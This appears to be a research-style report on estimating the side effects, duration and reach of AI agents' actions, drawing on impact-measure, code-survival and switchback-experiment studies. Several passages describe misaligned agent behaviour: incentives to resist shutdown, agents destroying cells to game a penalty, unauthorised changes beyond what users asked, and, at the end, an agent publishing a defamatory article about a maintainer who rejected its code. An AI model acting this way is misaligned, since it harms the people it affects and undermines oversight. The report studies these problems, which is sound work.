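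Some offsetting is therefore desirable. Vika suggests going back to the inaction baseline and using the reward to protect the result of the task, by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections. A reward large enough to stop offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no clear finished state. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off.

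A compromise in Naiff and Goel's review seems more practical for a company. The agent plans a whole stretch of work, and the measure compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing during that stretch. This gives the agent a reason to cancel the token before it finishes the work, but no reason to reverse a two-year-old server setting that other programs may now depend on. Measuring effects that appear after the stretch still requires a simulation, and the agent can still offset its own effects during the stretch.

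Offsetting and interference are mainly problems when an agent learns to reduce a penalty. An engineer who measures a finished action and does not train the agent on the result can use the inaction baseline with less worry about either.

### When doing nothing does damage

Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a motorway will crash if it stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, where inaction always ends in a crash, the stepwise baseline would not penalise the agent for spilling coffee in the car. The same problem arises when an agent is halfway through moving a company's database. If it stopped, nobody could use the database, so the agent could lose a few records and the outcome would still look better than the baseline.

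*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) defends using a bad default as the baseline. The baseline is meant to represent what would happen anyway, safe or not, so that the agent is not blamed for harm it did not cause. This makes sense for the sushi, but less for the database, where the agent created the dangerous default. Comparing the whole job with never starting it avoids this problem. The paper leaves the choice of default to later work and says the right choice may not be obvious.

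Whoever chooses the default can choose one that makes the agent's action look better by comparison. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes writing the do-nothing action into a contract in advance, so that the operator cannot pick a different default after seeing what the agent's action will cost.

### Two agents that excuse each other

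Suppose the company runs two agents, and each will email the spreadsheet to customers if the other does not. Agent A sends it. Without A's action, B would have sent the same file a minute later, so A's measured footprint is close to zero. B's would be just as small if B had sent it first. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing this problem, and adds that an agent could build its own backup during one task so that, in the next, the same outcome would have happened without it. A person can also be the backup, like the programmer who would have repaired the report by Friday.

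Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, which in effect means judging its impact as if the others were switched off. This rule counts the email's full impact as A's, but it misses effects that need both agents. In one of their examples, two AIs called Alice and Bob aim a laser at an asteroid. Each supplies one coordinate and assumes that the other is off. Alone, each has almost no impact, because the laser would miss. Together they deflect the asteroid, as the designers wanted, but two agents could cause harm in the same way.

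The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles both cases. It averages how much each participant adds to the outcome across all the orders in which they could join. If either agent would send the email, whoever joins first adds everything and the other adds nothing, so each gets half. If the laser needs both coordinates, whoever joins second adds everything, so each again gets half. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this method to divide blame between the steps of a single agent's work. In a test with a planted failure that required two bad steps, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing to an irrelevant step. Dividing blame between agents is this report's extension of the method, and it only works if somebody knows which agents and people to include.

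### Separating what people wanted

The baselines so far count the faster report as part of the agent's footprint, along with the unused token. Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing only worlds in which the agent's intended output is the same. If the output is an email, they would install a second system that produces random messages, so that there is a tiny chance of the same email going out even if the AI never runs. The penalty then compares two worlds in which this email goes out, one where the AI runs and one where it doesn't. Any remaining difference must come from something else, such as a token or a copied file. The penalty doesn't check the email itself, which they warn could still be very dangerous.

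They also suggest holding a result constant instead of a message. For example, an AI picks one of a thousand stocks, and if its pick does best, the owners announce that the advice was good. A random pick would have led to the same announcement one time in a thousand. The AI should then leave the world looking as it would after a lucky random pick. For the slow report, an engineer could compare the agent's repair with other ways the report might have come to load within five seconds. The comparison would not count the speed as an effect, but it would still count the token, since most programmers would not have created one.

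A simpler rule would exempt everything that follows from completing the task. Arbital objects that this allows too much. The rule would rightly exempt the owners of the pink cars noticing the colour, but if the paint contained self-replicating nanomachines, it would exempt their spread too. We could call the first consequence fine and the second bad, but an impact measure was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

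Arbital considers penalising only the consequences that are unusual among the ways of doing a task, which resembles holding the result constant. Most ways of painting a car lead people to notice, so the agent would not be penalised for that, but it would be penalised for making self-copying machines, because very few ways lead to them. However, this measure gives the agent no reason to do better than a typical approach. If the task is to shut down a nuclear plant, we want the agent to release less radioactivity than a typical shutdown would.

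*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the outcome with a list, written in advance, of the changes the user has authorised, so it doesn't need to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Its test has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. If the user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling the whole series is not on the list. The 11 models tested, many of them since replaced by newer ones, made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting. When the request was clear, the models made an unauthorised change in 4.1% of successful runs. The list can be used to check whether a change was authorised, but not whether it was harmful. It also covers only the agent's own changes, so it leaves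 out what 40 customers do after receiving an authorised email.

Arbital's fallback, ranking effects so that operators can review the large ones, holds up fairly well against these objections. The manager could approve a faster report and its ordinary consequences, then review the remaining effects, largest first. Nobody needs a formula for which effects are good. But the ranking has to put the important effects near the top, and a ranking by detectability would probably put the token last.

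### Running the world twice

The most direct way to estimate a footprint is to copy the world before the agent acts, run one copy with the agent and the other without it, and compare them. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test where this is easy. Each test level is a 26-by-26 grid where dots of "life" appear and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A small disturbance can die out, spread or grow back. The agent earns points for building some patterns or removing others, and its reward doesn't depend on what happens to the fragile green patterns nearby.

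To score side effects, the test runs the board for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished and records how often each kind of cell occupies each square. It does the same for a copy of the board that ran for the same length of time without the agent. The score is the earth-mover distance between the two records, which is the smallest total change that turns one into the other by moving, adding or removing cells. Moving a cell one square counts as 0.20, moving it five squares counts as 0.76, and adding or removing a cell counts as 1. Dividing by the largest possible disturbance puts different levels on the same scale.

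Some boards contain generators that create cells at random, so two runs differ even if the agent never touches them. With 1,000 recorded steps, this randomness produces a score of about 0.1 even when the agent has no effect. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so halving it would take 4,000 steps.

On boards without generators, agents trained only on their reward completed 76% of a removal task but did a lot of damage to green patterns, with a damage score of 0.27. Wainwright and Eckersley then added a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. At the highest weight they tried, the damage score fell to 0.10, but the agents completed only 53% of the task.

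On boards with generators, the same kind of penalty raised disturbance to the random yellow patterns from 0.09, about the level of chance, to 0.91. The agents were destroying new cells as they appeared so that the board would stay as it had started. This is the sushi failure again, but far more happens on these boards without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley could see it because they scored the agents against the inaction baseline instead of the one used in training.

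According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which also used the test, averaging over later steps gives the board time to settle. SafeLife can therefore distinguish a pattern that grows back from one that is gone for good. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later used SafeLife to test AUP. But the average does not show how long an effect lasts. A pattern that disappears for 500 steps and then returns unchanged gets the same score as one that permanently loses half its cells. To measure duration, a tester would have to make many pairs of runs and find the last step at which the two groups still differ.

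### Copies of a working computer

Engineers can now copy much of what an agent works with. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the chip company NVIDIA that copies a whole running environment, including its programs, memory, files and internal network connections. The copies share memory, and only the parts that one of them changes take up extra space. In a test with chip-design software, making a copy took 1.03 seconds, down from 86.5. At that speed, a company could make many pairs of runs before an agent changes a server setting.

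Services outside the copied environment are harder to copy. The system in *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) copies local files and programs, but it can extend a copy to a remote service only if that service supports separate branches, as some databases do. Otherwise it blocks the copy from using the service, so that two versions of the agent do not interfere with each other. It also prepares an undo step before making a remote change, and rejects any request for which it cannot prepare one. A tester could therefore try the server setting and perhaps the code merge in copies, but would have to send the email to a fake mail server.

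The agent itself is another source of variation. Shah reruns an agent from a chosen step and finds that models hosted by AI companies may answer differently each time, even at settings meant to remove randomness, so one run with the agent and one without are not enough. Redrawing an early decision also redraws every later one, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools, and the method does not cover real tools with side effects. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) also warns about reruns, because the text of an agent's history does not contain the hidden state of its surroundings or the changes in outside services.

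It also matters what testers examine after a run, because comparing only the logs of two runs could miss much of the difference between their effects. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) used one language model to read the record of what an agent did and another to inspect the environment the agent had changed. In two test environments, reading the record alone uncovered 53% of the confirmed harms, while doing both uncovered 94%. On another test, the figures were 67% and 77%.

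Nobody can copy the 40 customers, so each lives through only one of the two histories. The same is true of traders in a market, who also react to what other traders seem to know. A tester can simulate customers or traders, but the estimated footprint will be only as good as the tester's guesses about how people behave. The company could instead send the spreadsheet to 20 customers chosen at random and compare them with the other 20, much as researchers compare code written by agents with code written by people. If the two groups talk to each other, though, the effect will look smaller than it is.

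## Estimating how long effects last

Researchers have measured the effects of agents' actions most thoroughly in shared software projects, because a project's version history records when each line of code was added, when it changed and who changed it. If the agent at the company with the slow report merges new code, an engineer can later use that history to see how many days each line lasted, but an email leaves no comparable record.

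*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested the worry that AI agents write disposable code. It followed 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects through 2,794 pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers review before merging. GitClear, a company that analyses programming work, had reported that developers were rewriting or reverting a growing share of new lines within two weeks as AI coding assistants spread.

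### How long a line lives

The study uses survival analysis, a branch of statistics that deals with the time until something happens, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. A line's birth is the moment when somebody merges its pull request. Its event, if it occurs, is an update to the project's main version that deletes the line or changes it by even one character.

Many lines don't change during the period in which a study observes them. Rahman and colleagues stopped observing on 31 December 2025, at least five months after each merge. A line that was still unchanged then is censored, meaning they know only that it lasted at least until that date.

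Suppose an agent adds ten lines to a project over several weeks, and an engineer wants to estimate what share of them last longer than 30 days, counting each line's age from its own merge. Developers change two lines at an age of 10 days and one at 30 days. Three others last longer than 30 days. The remaining four are unchanged but only 20 days old when the engineer stops watching. Since three of the ten lines have changed, the estimate could be 70%, but this assumes that the four young lines will also last longer than 30 days. Leaving those four out gives 50%, which ignores that they survived for 20 days.

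The Kaplan–Meier curve uses each line for as long as the engineer could see it. At 10 days, 8 of 10 lines survive. At 30 days, 3 of the 4 lines still under observation survive. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so an estimated 60% of lines last longer than 30 days. In general,

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each age up to t at which any line changed. Here d is the number of lines that changed at that age, and n is the number that were unchanged and under observation just before it. The method assumes that lines which drop out of view would have gone on changing at the same rate as those that stay in view.

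By the end of the study, developers had changed 28.0% of the lines written by agents and 34.5% of those written by people, with every pull request weighted equally. Most lines were still unchanged when the study ended, so we don't know how long a typical line lasts. The lines that did change had a median age of about 40 days, but that figure excludes the lines that lasted longest.

Statisticians often compare two groups using the hazard, which here is the chance that a line unchanged until today will change today. The hazard ratio is the hazard for agents' lines divided by the hazard for human lines. If developers change 1 in 1,000 surviving human lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.83 means they change 0.83 in 1,000 surviving agent lines that day. A ratio below 1 means agents' lines last longer. Developers rewrite code more often in some projects than in others, so the study compared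 agents' lines only with human lines in the same project.

### Two answers from the same lines

The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93) when every pull request counted equally and 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20) when every line did. The second interval includes 1, so chance could explain the difference between agents' and people's code in that version. Neither estimate suggests that agents' code changes sooner than people's, which is evidence against the worry that agents' code is disposable.

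Rahman and colleagues explain the gap between the two answers with an invented project of 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody ever changes. Developers have then changed 91% of the lines (10,000 of 10,990) but only 1% of the pull requests, so the code looks short-lived by the first measure and very stable by the second. A company should count lines to estimate how much code its programmers will have to rewrite, and pull requests to learn what usually happens after an agent's merge.

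Even with the lower ratio, 0.83, agents' lines stayed unchanged only 0.8 days longer than people's on average in the first 90 days after a merge, and the true difference could easily be zero. The 0.83 is an average of a ratio that fell slowly, from 1.01 in the first two weeks to 0.85 between then and day 90, and 0.65 afterwards.

The ratio also varied by agent. It was 0.76 for a group made up mainly of GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, which work on tasks that a developer starts and reviews. For Devin, which developers give whole tasks to, it was 0.95, close to no difference.

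People wrote some of the code that the study counts as agents' work, because its dataset attributes a pull request to an agent by signs such as the account that opened it. In a random sample of 325 pull requests, Rahman and colleagues found that the agent had made every substantive change in 67.1%. An agent and a person had both made substantive changes in 21.8%, a person had made all of them in 6.2%, and the rest were unclear. Leaving out the sampled pull requests that people had written changed the hazard ratio only from 0.83 to 0.84. But when a person edited an agent's code before the merge, the lifetime of the resulting code reflects the work of both.

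### Predicting whether and when

An engineer who wants to grade an agent's merge beforehand has to forecast its effects. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict, at the time of the merge, whether developers would later change each file that an agent had worked on. A simple model using only a file's size and its number of changes in the previous three months reached an AUC of 0.78. This means that, given one file that later changed and one that did not, the model would rank the changed file as likelier to change 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used the words in the code reached only about 0.70.

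Predicting when a file would change was much harder. The researchers grouped the files that did change by whether they changed within a day, within a week, within a month, or later. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the files in a group and most of the files it puts there belong. The best models averaged 0.31 over the four groups, against 0.25 for random guessing. Ranking lines by length predicted which ones would change as well as the models did.

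For the slow report, an engineer could say that a large file colleagues edit every week will probably change again. This adds little, since developers later changed about 80% of the files in this test. The engineer could not say whether the agent's work will stay untouched for days or for months, so these forecasts would be of little use for an approval rule that needs a number of days.

### Eighty-eight versions of one comparison

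In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab reanalyzed the same pull requests, varying nine methodological choices, including how to track a line of code, which files to leave out, what counts as a change, how long to watch and how to calculate the uncertainty. Combining the options gave 88 versions of the survival comparison, which they call specifications. Half concern Devin, and half concern the four agents that people supervise more closely (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code).

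It is hard to follow a line as its file changes. If somebody inserts a line at the top of a file, every line below it gets a new number, and a program that follows lines by number may record all of them as changed. The researchers checked about 300 lines by hand and estimated that only 35.9% of the changes such a program reports are real, compared with 98.7% for a program that follows the text when it moves. Files that developers replace wholesale, such as copies of other people's software, also distort the count. During the study, 46.5% of human-written lines changed if those files are included, and 25.0% if they are excluded.

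The estimate also depends on what counts as a change. In a project called lingo.dev, a later update restyled 128 lines that Devin had written so that they would pass an automatic check. That update changed 128 lines if every edit counts, but only 17 if an edit must alter the structure of the surrounding code to count.

The estimate for Devin could be above or below 1. Every row of the table except the last compares Devin's code with human code from all projects.

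| What counts once | Hazard ratio for Devin | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each line, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Each pull request | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of adjacent lines | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Each line, compared only within the same project | 1.06 | 0.41 to 2.08 |

A single pull request explains much of this. It contains 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all the lines Devin added, and developers changed only 4.8% of its lines during the study. As in the invented project with 100 pull requests, one huge pull request skews the result, but here it makes the code look long-lived.

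How the uncertainty was calculated mattered even more. Developers often change many lines of a project at once, so the lines' survival times are not independent. Treating all 644,177 lines in the re-analysis as independent gives Devin's ratio of 0.90 an interval from 0.88 to 0.91, which looks like a firm finding. Clustering the errors by project accounts for this dependence and widens the interval to the one in the table.

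When Rahman and colleagues treated lines as independent, they found that Devin's code changed sooner than people's in 15 of the 22 specifications that compared the two across all projects. When they clustered the errors by project, they found this in only 3. To see how often chance would produce such a result, they repeated the analysis 500 times, each time shuffling the labels for who wrote each pull request. About a third of the runs gave that result in at least 3 specifications.

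None of the 22 specifications that compared code within the same project showed a difference in how long Devin's code and human code lasted. But only 31 projects contained both, so the researchers could reliably have detected only a difference of about threefold or more, and we can't tell from these data whether Devin's code outlasts human code. The evidence is stronger for the supervised agents. With errors clustered by project, 24 of their 44 specifications showed that agents' code lasted longer, and one showed that it changed sooner. Most of that advantage comes from Copilot.

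### Studies that disagree

Earlier studies of agents' code had conflicting results, and Rahman and colleagues ran approximations of five of those studies' designs on this one dataset. Popescu and colleagues had reported that human code survives longer than code from every agent they studied. In the approximation of that study, 91.7% of human lines were unchanged after three weeks. The share was lower for Claude Code (81.8%) and Devin (88.6%) but higher for Codex (93.2%) and Copilot (96.1%). When Rahman and colleagues compared agents' code with human code within the same projects, only Copilot's differed, and it lasted longer.

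Xia and Miller found no overall difference in survival, and the re-run gave the same result. They also found that developers change agents' code to fix bugs about 1.5 times as often as people's. In the re-run, that ratio was 0.68 when simple keyword rules identified the bug fixes and 1.37 when language models did, and neither differed significantly from 1. The two methods can label the same change differently. For example, the keyword rules classed the restyling update to Devin's code as a bug fix because its title begins with "fix", while two of the three language models classed it as an improvement to existing code.

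Kraishan reported that developers revise some agents' pull requests less than people's. The re-run found this for Copilot, but no agent's pull requests differed from people's once the analysis accounted for the project. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only confirmed bug fixes within 30 days and found more of them after agents' pull requests. The re-run could not test this because the dataset does not record confirmed fixes. It came closest to reproducing Sawada and colleagues' finding that people do about 83% of the later work on files that agents create, with a figure of 88.2%.

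Much of the apparent disagreement about agents could therefore come from differences in measurement. But the re-runs are only approximate, and all of this code dates from before August 2025. Agents have become much more capable since then.

### The line and what it did

Even if researchers solved all these problems and could say exactly how long each line lasts, they would know only the lifetime of an artefact, something the agent made. Its effects can end long before or long after the artefact itself does.

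The agent's new code for the slow report might include a rule for orders in a currency the company never uses, and that rule could stay in the program for ten years without running. Another line might round prices the wrong way. A colleague corrects it after two days, but 40 customers have already received wrong totals, and the refunds and arguments take months. Survival analysis would record a lifetime of ten years for the unused rule and two days for the rounding mistake.

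Rahman and colleagues point out that code may survive because it sits in a part of a system that developers rarely change. For example, lines in test files, which check other code and normally do nothing for customers, changed later than other lines. Test lines made up 35.6% of the supervised agents' lines and 24.1% of people's. Adjusting for this difference and for each file's history removed about a quarter of the agents' overall advantage.

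A line's effect can also outlast a change to the line. If a colleague renames a variable in the agent's code, the line's life ends by the study's definition, but the report still loads as fast as before. In the re-analysis, Rahman and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which Devin had changed its own earlier code, and in 14 of them the change continued the work of the original pull request. People made 87.7% of the later updates that changed agents' code. Some of this later work is itself a lasting effect of the merge, but survival analysis records it as the end of the line's life.

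The larger problem is that measuring how long a line survives doesn't account for what would have happened without the agent. If a programmer would otherwise have made the repair by Friday, most of the effect of the agent's lines ends then, though the lines can stay in the program for years. Comparing agents' code with people's doesn't solve this, because the people were mostly doing different tasks. The comparison can still help a company plan maintenance, since it shows whether agents' code lasts longer than human code.

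The survival time of a line of code measures how long an agent's effect stays detectable to someone who reads the current version of the program and looks for the agent's text. For customers, or for the engineers who watch the servers, it is only a rough proxy and can overestimate or underestimate how long the effect lasts.

### Switching a treatment on and off

Online platforms can use switchback experiments to measure how long an effect itself lasts. Suppose a ride-hailing company wants to test a new pricing rule. If it applies the rule to half of its drivers, their behaviour will affect the other half, and the comparison will be misleading. The company can instead switch the whole city between the old and new rules, choosing one at random for each period.

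The trouble is that one period affects the next. Drivers who moved across the city because of the new rule are still there when the old one returns. In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) treat this carryover as something to measure by its order, m, the number of periods for which a past treatment can still influence the outcome. They cite research suggesting that the effects of surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, typically fade within one or two hours.

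Their test for m, the number of periods an effect lasts after the treatment period, compares two experiments, one designed for a short carryover and one for a longer carryover. In their simulation, the treatment raises the outcome by 3 in the period when it is on and by 3 in each of the next two periods, so the true m is 2. A treatment left on permanently raises the outcome by 9.

An experiment built for a carryover of one period uses only the outcomes for which the current and previous periods had the same setting. A coin toss decided the period before those, so its contribution of 3 turns up equally often on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. This experiment therefore finds an effect of 6 on average. An experiment built for two periods requires three matching periods in a row and finds the full 9. If the carryover really lasted at most one period, both would give the same answer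 on average, so a large enough gap between them shows that it lasts longer. The test divides the gap by its estimated standard error:

z = |estimate 1 − estimate 2| / √(variance 1 + variance 2)

With 120 periods, one simulated run gave estimates of 1.86 and 7.25. The gap of 5.39 was smaller than its standard error of 5.8, so a gap this large would arise by chance about 35% of the time. The corresponding probability was still 16% with 1,020 periods. It fell to 3.7% with 2,010 periods, low enough to reject the hypothesis that the carryover lasts at most one period. The test also correctly failed to reject a carryover of at most two periods.

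If each period is an hour, 2,010 periods take 84 days, and the test needs two experiments of that length. Bojinov and colleagues recommend making an experiment more than 100 times as long as the carryover it is designed for. Yet ride-hailing experiments seldom last longer than two weeks and typically find effects of 0.5% to 2%, according to *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024). A company that runs the test for two weeks and finds no carryover may have too little data to detect it.

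*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) describes a newer test that keeps false alarms under control even with few coin tosses. It tests possible carryover lengths from shortest to longest and stops at the first one it cannot reject. The last rejected length is a lower bound on how long the effect lasts. The test could show engineers that an effect lasts more than three hours, but not that it ends within five. As with lines of code, the amount of data can be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, a platform records 20,000 ride requests but switches its price in blocks of 1,000, so it has only 20 independent coin tosses.

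Researchers need less data if they assume that an effect fades in a regular way. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) assumes that past actions lose influence exponentially, much as the cleared cache lost 10% of its remaining effect each day. Its method leaves out the observations just after each switch. If they are kept, the error shrinks no faster than the cube root of the number of periods grows, so cutting it to a tenth takes at least 1,000 times as many periods. Leaving them out would reduce that to fewer than 200 times as many for an experiment that began with 1,000 periods, according to the paper's formula.

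Real effects may not fade so steadily. In *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, Xiong, Chin and Taylor (2024) examined 149 two-week experiments on a ride-sharing platform, covering 890 pairs of an experiment and a local market. For each pair, they estimated the total effect of a change after it had been on for one minute, two minutes and so on, up to 56. They then smoothed the estimates into curves, and 68% of the curves switched between positive and negative. Surge pricing could cause this, because higher prices put riders off at once but gradually attract drivers, which shortens waiting times and brings riders back. Some of the switches may be noise, since the raw estimates varied a lot from minute to minute. But someone who checked just as a curve crossed zero would wrongly conclude that the change had no effect.

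### Applying the method to an agent

Bojinov and colleagues' method would suit the server setting from the slow report, though they did not study AI agents. Every few hours, a script could randomly apply either the old memory limit or the agent's new one, while engineers record how fast the other programs on the server run. The method would also suit the new code if the programmers put it behind a feature flag, a switch that turns code on and off without deleting it. The agent's lines would then stay in the program while their effects came and went, so the engineers could measure the effects separately from the lines.

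The experiment could not be repeated with the email, because the 40 customers would still remember the price. A script could create and cancel the access token at random, but there would be no outcome to measure unless a thief found the token.

The engineers would also need time. To test whether the setting goes on affecting other programs for more than four hours after they change it back, they could run two experiments on similar servers, one designed for effects that last up to four hours and the other for effects that last up to eight. If the test runs for 100 times the longer of these periods, it takes 800 hours, or about 33 days. The same test with one week and two weeks would take 1,400 days, or nearly four years, and the company may well have replaced both servers by then. Using many similar servers at once would shorten the wait, provided that they do not affect each other.

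The coin tosses also have to stay secret. A colleague who knows that the old setting returns at noon might hold back a large job until then, and so might an agent that can read the schedule. The outcome before noon would then depend on what happens after noon, and both tests for carryover assume that this doesn't happen. Liu and Zhong offer a separate test for such anticipation.

Switching the whole agent on and off would be harder still. Everything it merged, sent or created while on would remain after it was switched off, so the carryover could last as long as the experiment. Bojinov and colleagues warn that in this situation their estimates usually become too noisy to use.

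## Estimating how far effects spread

An engineer who measures an action's reach by counting the systems it affects may rank two actions in the opposite order from one who counts organisations or people, or who measures distance in kilometres.

Suppose the company with the slow report keeps its database server in a data centre 900 km away. The agent's new memory setting changes the speed of four programs that share the server, and two engineers notice. The 40 customers who receive the spreadsheet all run businesses within 10 km of the office and use two mail providers between them.

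| What counts as distance | Server setting | Emailed spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | 5 (the server and four programs) | 3 (the company's mail system and two providers) |
| Outside organisations | 0 | 42 (40 customers and two providers) |
| People who learn something | 2 | 40 |
| Farthest point | 900 km | 10 km |

The setting's effects reach farther in systems and kilometres, and the email's effects reach farther in organisations and people. Kilometres are probably the least useful of the four measures here, since an email crosses an ocean as easily as a street. It seems better to report the other three separately, because combining them into one number would require someone to decide how many slow programs equal one informed customer.

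### What an action could reach

Security engineers often estimate an action's reach in advance by working out everything it could affect, which they call its blast radius. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on trust and authorisation in AI agents, describes a common way to compute it. An engineer draws a graph of permissions, with an arrow from each user or program to every resource it may use, and finds everything the agent can reach by following the arrows. The same method works for dependencies, with an arrow, for example, from a database server to each program that relies on it.

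In an invented graph for the server setting, the engineer starts at the server, adds every system one arrow away, then every system one arrow away from those, and stops when a round adds nothing new. Each system counts only once, so loops in the graph don't inflate the total.

| Arrows from the server | Systems added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The database server | 1 |
| 1 | The report, billing, stock and payroll programs | 5 |
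| 2 | A payment company (through billing) and two suppliers (through stock) | 8 |
| 3 | The payment company's bank | 9 |

The blast radius is nine systems, although the setting affected only five. The graph shows that a delay in billing could eventually cause trouble at the bank, but not whether it did or how likely that was. If trouble passed along each arrow one time in ten, it would get from the server to the bank one time in 1,000, yet the bank adds as much to the blast radius as the billing program does. Shi and colleagues leave likelihood out deliberately, because they want an upper limit on the possible damage.

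One reason to estimate only a limit is that nobody can always predict what an agent will do with its permissions. Shi and colleagues prove this with an imaginary agent that runs another program and deletes everything if that program ever finishes. A checker that could always determine whether such an agent was safe could also determine whether any given program will finish, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm can solve it. The proof rules out a checker that is right about every possible agent, but an engineer might still make good forecasts about the agent that repairs reports.

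The total is an upper limit only if the graph includes every arrow. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to read email could use it to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links. Those links could open accounts missing from the graph.

Other organisations' reactions are even easier to leave out. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent built into the Doubao AI Phone reportedly got many of its users locked out of services such as WeChat and Alipay in December 2025. The users had asked it to grab tickets or flash-sale goods, and it tapped the screen faster than any person could. The services' security systems flagged it as a bot and froze the accounts. The agent had permission for every tap, but a graph of the phone's permissions would have had no arrow for a payment service's decision to freeze someone's money.

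For the email, the graph runs from the company's mail system through the two providers to 40 customers. It stops there because the company doesn't know whom the customers write to. Some may never open the message, while others may forward it to ten people, so the number of people who read it could be lower or higher than 40.

### Following the records

After an action, an investigator can look for what it affected. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three kinds of measures that would help: identifiers that show whether an agent is involved in an interaction and which one, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. The paper notes that whoever runs an agent can generally see all its outputs, but a tool's provider sees only those that concern its own service.

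The company's log would show that the agent sent 40 messages, and the mail providers' logs would show that they arrived. Customers could tell from an identifier on each message that it came from an agent. But if a customer reads a price aloud over the phone, the listener doesn't get the identifier, and neither the company nor its mail provider has a record of the call.

Investigators can also lose track of an agent's effects inside the company if the agent passes part of its work to another agent. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. If the second agent keeps its own log under another name, searching for the first agent's identifier will miss what the second one did.

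Data provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since, so it tracks the data instead of the agent. Shi and colleagues use provenance to judge the data an agent receives, so that the agent trusts its user's instructions more than a page from the open internet. To measure reach, the company would need the same kind of record for data the agent sends out, such as a label in the spreadsheet that every later copy keeps. This could work inside the company, where engineers choose the software. Outside the company, anyone who takes a screenshot or retypes a price makes a copy without the label, usually unintentionally.

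Some effects would be hard to find even in perfect records. Chan and colleagues call an impact diffuse if it is difficult to observe and most apparent across many individual cases. Their example is an agent that screens, interviews and hires people for a company. Any bias might be hard to spot in one company's decisions, and the worst consequences might appear only when someone looks at the use of such agents across many companies. Even if each company logged its own decisions, someone would still have to combine the logs.

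### The article about Scott Shambaugh

An incident in February 2026 shows how far an effect can travel beyond an agent's permissions. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting program that people download about 130 million times a month. He recounts in a series of four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), that an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a person who understands the change to be involved.

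The agent responded with an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog. It had researched Shambaugh online, and it mixed what it found with invented details to argue that prejudice and insecurity had motivated the rejection. The agent then posted a link to the article under the closed proposal (Willison, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February, evening | The agent begins 59 hours of continuous activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code |
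| About eight hours later | It publishes the article |
| 12 February | Shambaugh publishes the first of the four posts |
| 13 February | The technology site Ars Technica runs a story with invented quotes from Shambaugh |
| 15 February | Ars Technica replaces the story with an editor's note |
| About 17 February | The person who ran the agent comes forward anonymously |

A permission graph drawn on 9 February would have looked reassuring, because the agent could propose changes to matplotlib but not approve them, and it could write on its own blog. Its proposed code never reached matplotlib's users. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, regardless of who wrote it.

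The article spread through search engines and people instead. A day after the incident, it was on the first page of Google results for Shambaugh's name, according to an interview in *Are you ready for AI to defame you online?* from WTOP, a Washington radio station. Mossdorf's *WTF* told the story to readers of the German technology site heise. Somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story becoming popular on the forum Hacker News. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's blog. This is one person's impression, not a survey, but it suggests that readers' reactions depended on which account they read first.

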